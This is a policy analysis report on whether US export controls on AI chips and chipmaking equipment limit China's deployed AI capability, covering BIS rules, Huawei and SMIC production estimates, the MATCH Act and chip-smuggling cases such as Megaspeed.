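# The gate-without-fence hypothesis: does controlling AI hardware control the AI that gets deployed?

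## What the hypothesis says and how to test it

In October 2022 the United States placed broad restrictions on the AI chips that China could buy and on the machines that Chinese firms could use to make their own. Japan and the Netherlands, the two other countries that produce advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar rules. These measures are input controls, which are legal restrictions on something needed to build or run AI, not on the AI itself. Governments adopt them to control deployed capability, or what AI systems in actual use can do, as distinct from what a laboratory could build.

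The gate-without-fence hypothesis holds that controlling AI hardware gives a government little control over the AI that gets deployed. The name compares hardware controls to a gate in an open field, which stops only the people who try to walk through it. On this view, rivals can still gain AI capability through smuggled chips, rented computers, cheaper training methods and copied models. Defenders of the controls reply that smugglers, renters and copiers all need chips, so restricting chips would still limit how good a rival's AI is, how soon it arrives and how much of it can run.

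US officials have preferred a different metaphor, the "small yard, high fence". *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, explains it as restricting a narrow set of the most advanced technologies while leaving other trade alone. Proponents of the hypothesis don't object to how narrow that set is, but they doubt that the controls form a fence around it.

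### From the factory to the user

The chain starts with chipmaking equipment, above all the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The densest chips call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each, and it has never had a licence to sell one to China. Chipmakers can use older deep ultraviolet machines to print finer patterns than the machines were designed for by splitting each pattern into several coarser exposures, but this is less efficient.

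Firms such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China next use the machines to fabricate chips, including accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of memory chips stacked in layers so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that HBM raises the transfer rate more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with ordinary memory to 3.35 terabytes a second.

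Chips in a data centre supply compute, the computing power that trains or runs AI. Analysts count compute in operations or in chips. Because chips differ, they often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, instead uses total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

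Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run, far fewer than its training took. But popular models run in many copies, and the paper cites company estimates, now several years old, that inference makes up 60 to 90 percent of machine-learning work.

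Some developers skip parts of this chain. With remote access, a firm uses chips in another country over a network instead of importing them. With distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's stronger model, which avoids repeating much of the work. Anyone with enough hardware can also run or alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters.

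### What Washington has restricted since 2022

The rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction.

- **October 2022.** BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to plants that make advanced chips (for logic chips, those at 16 or 14 nanometres and below). Americans also needed a licence to help such plants.
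- **October 2023.** The first rule had tested both a chip's performance and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia had lawfully sold China versions with slower links. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, roughly performance per unit of chip area. It also required licences for chip sales anywhere in the world to firms with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
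- **December 2024.** BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and HBM. It put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, the US register of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.
- **January 2025, abandoned in May 2025.** The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended chip licensing across the world. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes country allocations counted in TPP and a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) ended enforcement.
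- **January 2026.** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for China. Applications to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000, had faced a presumption of denial and now get case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers.
- **November 2026.** A rule in force since 19 November tightened them again, mainly by requiring licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

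Officials have given military reasons from the start. In 2022 BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. A year later it added radar, signals intelligence, jamming and electronic warfare. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader goal in September 2022, calling for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI (quoted by CSIS). The December 2024 announcement listed two objectives, "slowing" China's development of advanced AI with military uses and impairing its domestic chip industry.

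The January 2026 rule rests on a rather different idea. BIS wrote its conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States and to keep Chinese orders from crowding out American buyers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) see a further goal, to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, and judge that the sales are not achieving it. By November, BIS (2026) was again describing its task as closing gaps, this time to stop people from using remote computing to get round the existing limits.

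The aims in these announcements are to slow China's progress in advanced AI, keep it further behind, and limit how much it has, not to keep advanced AI out of China altogether. It would therefore be unfair to call the controls a failure because a good Chinese model exists, or a success because Chinese firms complain about chips.

### The argument for chips and the argument against

Sastry and colleagues focus on hardware partly because compute matters a great deal. The largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months since 2010, and basic measures of model performance improve smoothly as training compute grows. They also point to four properties that make compute easier to govern than the data, the algorithms or the finished model.

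Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and large data centres can cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. A published algorithm has neither feature, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on ASML's machines to do so, while Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of accelerator, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

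This is a good argument that hardware is the best place to act, but it does not show that acting there is enough, and Sastry and colleagues do not claim that it does. They were writing about how governments might oversee AI in general, both at home and abroad, and they rated the trained model low on detectability and quantifiability. They also concede that controlling compute works badly against small deployments, particularly once weights are freely available, and against specialised military systems that need little compute.

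Critics focus on these points. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London international affairs institute, gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Demand is so strong that sellers evade the rules through grey markets. Developers increasingly rely not only on more computing power but also on better algorithms to improve their models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. How much a country gains from AI depends on how widely its people and firms use it, and smaller models are often enough for that.

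The commentary concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but its evidence is weaker than that. It shows that routes round the controls exist but barely addresses how much comes through them, and the commentary even concedes that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. The point about widespread use may also support the controls, because serving millions of people takes a lot of chips even if each answer needs little computing. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* bases its defence of the controls on this, arguing that Chinese companies can serve customers abroad without the very best chips but still need an enormous number of decent ones.

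### Four conditions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating control as a single thing that either holds or breaks. Control of an input becomes control of deployed capability only when four conditions hold together:

1. The input is necessary. Nobody can reach the capability without it, or with a great deal less of it.
2. Buyers can get the input only through the controlled supplier.
3. Nobody can copy the finished model or imitate it.
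4. Running the model takes the same input as building it did.

Nuclear weapons come fairly close to meeting all four. A bomb needs fissile material, few plants in the world can make that material, a design alone is not a weapon, and each further bomb needs material of its own. AI seems to differ most in how easily it can be copied. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the new owner doesn't have to repeat the training.

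Each way around the controls challenges a particular condition of the hypothesis. More efficient training and military systems that run on small processors both weaken the claim that large numbers of advanced chips are necessary. Chinese firms can also get computing power without a licensed purchase, by using Huawei's chips, smuggling chips or renting data centres, although the rented chips are still American products that American law can reach. Distillation and open weights make it possible to copy models, but running the copies still requires chips, which is why the sale of mid-range chips to China has become so contentious.

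The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of an excellent model. Restricting a rival's training chips now does little to keep that model from the rival, since somebody else has already trained it. But if the model needs scarce accelerators to run, the rival can still run only as many copies as its chips allow. The failure of one condition has changed what the control limits, but has not necessarily made the control useless.

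### Ceiling, lag and volume

Hardware controls can limit a country's AI in three ways. They can lower its ceiling, which is the best capability it reaches. They can increase its lag, which is the time it takes to reach a given capability. They can also reduce its volume, which is the amount of AI the country can run, whether measured in copies, users or answers.

Ceiling and lag are two ways to measure the same gap. On a graph of the best AI available to each of two countries over time, the vertical distance between the two rising lines at any date is the difference in ceiling, and the horizontal distance is the lag. A country that is always nine months behind eventually gets everything the leader has, but on any given day it has the weaker system. Whether that matters depends on the use, since nine months may decide a contest to find software flaws but mean very little to a hospital.

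The number of copies a developer can run is largely separate from how good the model is. If one copy occupies 30 chips, then 3,000 chips run 100 copies and 300,000 chips run 10,000 copies of the same model. But more chips can also improve the results, since Sastry and colleagues point out that a developer can run many copies on the same problem and pick the best answer.

These distinctions change the verdict on the same evidence. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) found that controls on equipment had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that Chinese models were about as good as American ones on benchmarks. It also found that a shortage of chips might be hampering their use at scale. The benchmark results support the hypothesis on the ceiling, while the possible shortage perhaps counts against it on volume. The evidence on volume was unclear,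 though, because media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle. A count of chips therefore shows only how much AI a country could run.

National chip totals can also mislead about the ceiling. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, but argued that this was the wrong comparison, because one Chinese laboratory with enough chips in one place could match the largest American training runs while the country as a whole stayed far behind. On this account, the controls aim to make entry so difficult that patched-together stocks of chips no longer suffice. CSIS expected that to happen only as training runs grew to need millions of chips.

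The hypothesis therefore has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, hardware controls have no real effect on ceiling, lag or volume, so a single clear effect on any of them would refute it. In the weak form, the controls affect some of the three but not all. The weak form is much easier to believe, but it is of little use until someone specifies which of the three the controls affect, by how much, and for which users. The users matter because an army that wants a program to sort radar signals and a company that wants a hundred million customers need different volumes.

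The hypothesis is about AI in use, so proof that China has fewer or worse chips does not refute even its strong form unless someone also shows that the shortage affects the systems people run. The export rules also deliberately allowed some chip sales. According to AI Frontiers, China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. A strong Chinese model trained on such chips is evidence about where BIS set the limit, but much weaker evidence about whether a stricter limit would have worked.

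The right comparison is with what would have happened in China without the controls, which analysts have to reconstruct because nobody can observe it. For chipmaking, AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, and would probably have bought many more, if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure.

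## Huawei, SMIC and the controls on chipmaking equipment

Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine denies a rival every chip the machine would have made over its working life, while blocking a shipment of AI chips denies it only those chips. Equipment controls are also easier to enforce, since an EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and only ASML makes it. Hardware controls should therefore have the most effect when applied to equipment, and if they can limit a rival's AI at all, they should do so here. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the obvious test case, together with SMIC, the foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) on which Huawei increasingly depends.

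### Printing dense chips without EUV

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Without EUV, SMIC has to use repeated DUV exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, and adds another chance of a defect. A plant with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers, and more of the chips on each wafer are defective.

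SMIC has made a lot of progress with this method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, and TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

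SMIC also has to discard many of the chips it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields (the share of chips that work) below 50 percent at SMIC and around 90 percent at TSMC for 7-nanometre-class chips. If a wafer cost the same at both firms, each working chip would cost SMIC nearly twice as much, even before counting the cost of the extra exposures.

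Defects lower the yield of large chips most, because a single defect can ruin a whole die (the individual piece of silicon). Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. An 800-square-millimetre die is 5.8 times as large, so at the same density of defects its yield would be 0.7 to the power of 5.8, or about 12 percent.

Huawei seems to have put less silicon in each of its newest AI chips, the Ascend 950, to get more chips that work. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, contained two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. At the same illustrative defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield per die from about 18 to 35 percent.

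### Memory as a second limit

Huawei's chips also need HBM, which the United States has controlled since December 2024. Chinese firms anticipated the controls and stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of that year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. Equipment controls also hold CXMT back because, according to AI Frontiers, it cannot buy EUV machines or several other advanced tools. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified HBM as Huawei's bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

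The shortage shows in what Huawei is building. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

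Of the 1.5 million chips, half have no HBM, another third depend on foreign HBM, and only 240,000 combine advanced logic with Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two memory distributors and calls them highly speculative.

In September 2025, Huawei promised that the 950PR would use its own HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The finished chip moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks Huawei used a cheaper type of memory instead. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Writing the answer requires rereading the model's weights repeatedly, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which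 handles that stage.

### A twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, forecast that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. They put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 at about a seventh of that of Nvidia's B300, at 2 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers against 13.5 quadrillion. Multiplying the two ratios, the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips would be about one twenty-eighth of Nvidia's.

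Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips provide roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia's. Because both companies make more than one kind of chip, it divides each chip's speed, usually measured on 8-bit numbers, by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips made. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, or 3.9 each. Nvidia's total is 26 times as large, so Huawei's is just under 4 percent of it, or 6 percent at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

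Estimates of Huawei's chip output can be far off. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. If the 2026 estimate were also too low by a factor of four, Huawei would still reach only about 15 percent of Nvidia's total. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, assumed 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and also arrived at 4 percent, falling to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production.

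The performance gap looked much smaller in 2025, when Blablová and Rahman found that the best American chip was only three times as fast as the 910C on 16-bit numbers, compared with a gap of about ten times in 2018. The two comparisons use different number formats, so the gap has not simply doubled. But the 910C owed much of its performance to dies made by TSMC. It is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100, while the newer 950 is equivalent to only half, so part of the apparent Chinese progress came from Taiwanese manufacturing.

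Real performance probably differs from these figures in both directions. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek gave up trying to train a model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. But some inference depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and for that work the 950DT may match the B300 per dollar if it sells for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

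The comparison covers only one year's production by two companies. It leaves out AI chips designed by other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers buy, rent and smuggle. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that the controls limit how much AI China can run on its own hardware, though weaker evidence about how capable China's best models can be. Blablová and Rahman concluded that dependence on Chinese chips would not prevent developers from training frontier models but would make it much more costly.

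### What the forecast to 2030 assumes

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, in both chip performance and total production. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. The first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 should be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. The performance gap can grow even if the lag in years stays constant. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to rise from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

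The forecast assumes that China does not get EUV machines before 2030, so SMIC stays with 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes. It also assumes that Huawei delivers the chips on its roadmap and that Nvidia keeps improving. Finally, it assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, while Huawei's share of those wafers falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for memory.

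With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits the gap between the two companies into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory factor shrinks to 11 but the computing factor grows to 9, for a gap of about 100 times. The memory shortage therefore accounts for most of the gap now, but the lack of advanced lithography matters more as Chinese memory production grows.

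More memory would help Huawei, but it would still produce far less than Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates an output of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

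That last number is also between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's total 2026 production. Huawei could be far behind in 2030 and still produce enough chips to run an enormous amount of AI by today's standards. In that case, the equipment controls would have delayed that volume by years without preventing it.

### How Huawei makes up for weaker chips

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media in 2025 that the company's chips were still a generation behind, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei is trying to compensate with larger packages, low-precision arithmetic, very large linked systems and, eventually, stacked logic.

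Huawei's original roadmap called for the Ascend 970 to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950. SMIC's denser process accounts for a factor of only 1.2, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies or more dies per chip. This makes each chip more powerful but uses more of SMIC's wafers, so it adds little to the total computing power Huawei can produce. The dies and their memory sit side by side in the finished device, called a package, and a single assembly failure can waste all the good silicon in it.

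Low-precision arithmetic gets more computation out of each wafer. With similar circuits, a chip can perform roughly twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Huawei updated its roadmap in September 2026 to favour such formats, and Somala and Bye report that it now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations. However, the method helps only with work that tolerates lower precision, and Nvidia uses it too.

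Huawei competes best in linking chips together. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack, and any two of them can exchange data at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans to ship one of 8,192, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. Huawei cannot connect that many chips to one another at full speed, so it groups them into racks of 64, with 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested.

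Linking many weak chips together can work well for models made up of many specialised parts, only a few of which handle any given piece of text. Programmers can spread the parts across the chips and keep most of the traffic local. However, this approach uses more power, needs more complicated software and adds equipment that can fail. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well it works. A SuperPoD could raise the limit on the computing power available to a single Chinese laboratory, but it would not increase China's total supply of chips, since its 8,192 chips come out of the same 1.5 million.

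Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wiring, though the transistors themselves remain 7-nanometre-class. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, gained 54 percent in density and used 41 percent less power.

AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. At the illustrative yields above, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work (0.7 times 0.7), but only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack far denser logic in 2028.

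In this part of the supply chain, LogicFolding is still the best example of a way around the export controls. Most of the machines that bond the layers together are not controlled, and they come from European firms such as Besi and EV Group. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. However, the controls cover some of the tools for stacking three or more layers, which Huawei will probably need to reach its 2031 density target.

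### Ordering the chips from Taiwan

A Chinese chip designer does not need SMIC or any Chinese machine if a foreign foundry will make its chips. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so Huawei used intermediaries. TSMC officially made the dies for Sophgo, another Chinese company, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. It maintains that it complied with the rules.

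Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that Huawei's shell companies received more than 2 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for about a million chips, more than Huawei's entire production in 2025. For a time, this one route supplied Huawei with more advanced logic than China's own factories did. It was a serious failure of the controls, but it also shows how badly Huawei needed foreign equipment, even when another company was operating it.

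Such orders were hard for the foundry to spot. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that some restricted AI chips have fewer transistors, and that a customer could order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes stopped foundries from examining a customer's design files, which are hard to interpret anyway.

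In that rule, BIS reversed the burden of proof. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, wherever it is going. They can overcome the presumption if the designer is on a BIS-approved list or meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer, or if an approved packaging company checks the chip. The rule relies on facts that a manufacturer can verify for itself, such as the process it used and the number of transistors, rather than the customer's claims about performance.

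A Chinese company could exploit the third route by hiding behind a designer in another country. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in places that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the available routes now depend on where a designer, or its ultimate parent company, is based. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the change as a sharp cut to a fast track for approved packagers, and reports fears that it will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

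These rules should make another Sophgo less likely, but they still depend on someone finding out who really owns a customer.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls will be self-defeating because they force China to build its own industry. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said at the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The best-known evidence is the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market. Its share was about 90 percent before the controls, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50 percent.

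A shortage of Nvidia chips could plausibly improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI laboratories use it, find its faults and ask for fixes. Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but finds that CANN, Huawei's software, is still years behind Nvidia's and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

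The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness, a year before Washington began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales, and large state investments followed. This weakens the claim that the controls created the ambition, but they may still have affected how hard China pursued it. Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia surely have more reason to help Huawei now.

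But trying harder doesn't necessarily mean producing more. A ban on Nvidia's best chips will reduce Nvidia's market share even if Chinese factories don't make any more chips. Huang also had a commercial interest in his argument, since he was lobbying for permission to sell. China almost certainly does not make more AI chips than it would have with free access to foreign machines. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

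The objection is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei can't make enough chips for them without the lithography machines that equipment controls block.

The most important assumption behind the forecast of a four-year lag is that China will not soon make its own EUV machines. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to do so before 2030. Even after the first machine works, SMIC would need many reliable ones and time to learn to use them.

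### The MATCH Act and the older machines

The existing controls leave a large gap, since SMIC makes all its advanced chips on DUV machines, many of them imported, and foreign engineers still service them. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close this gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China, name five Chinese chip firms as restricted by law, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they failed to make progress, the Commerce Department would extend US jurisdiction to foreign-made tools that use US technology, software or components.

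The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales. The EUV controls only keep SMIC from improving, but without maintenance the machines it already has would gradually stop working. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending service could make the machines that produce Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. If that is right, the bill would reduce Huawei's current capacity of 1.5 million chips a year. It would also give China its strongest reason yet to learn to maintain and replace the machines itself.

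The allies would bear much of the cost. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) that China accounts for about a fifth of the company's sales and that the Dutch government considers the MATCH Act an unacceptable extension of American law.

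The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a president would find the bill's controls much harder to undo than BIS's rules. The bill had not passed by early December 2026. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might slip to 2027. A day later, the Dutch trade minister was heading to Washington to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

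## Megaspeed and the restricted chips that reached China

Huawei's shortage of good chips matters less if Chinese companies can get Nvidia's best ones despite the controls. AI chips are far easier to move and resell than lithography machines, and customs officers rarely recognize them.

The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. The dispute is over whether some of the chips also went to China.

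### What Nvidia found at Megaspeed

In October 2025 Nvidia said that its staff had visited Megaspeed and found no evidence of diversion, meaning the sending of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or use. Although Megaspeed had $4.6 billion of hardware, Nvidia described it as "running a small commercial cloud", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

Late in 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but couldn't find the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. Nvidia listed eight data centre operators as visited, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

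Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The missing chips may have been in storage. A rental company would lose a lot of money by leaving so many chips idle, though delays in building data centres could explain why they weren't in use.

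The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List in November 2026. BIS will by default refuse applications for licences to supply them. The listing cites a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the listing does not state that any diversion occurred. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), but that does not establish that diversion occurred either.

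Megaspeed could have a legal problem even if every chip is where it should be, because US rules restrict sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, has traced Megaspeed's ownership. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

### Charges and allegations in other cases

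US prosecutors went further with Super Micro, an American server maker, and in March 2026 charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that several employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent them on. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, although another passage alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. A Bangkok firm reportedly received the servers. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

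The other cases are smaller or less well documented. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 10,000 chips. A plea deal in the Hao Global case provides firmer evidence, but only for 1,776 H100s. Two anonymous sources told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange much larger shipments, which brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. That claim has not been tested in court, and some of those chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

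Most of these cases involve middlemen, so they provide little evidence of who ends up using the chips. One exception is Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Chinese financing filings indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, smuggled chips are helping to train or run some of China's best models.

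### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on chips leaving the legal supply chain with one based on chips for sale in China.

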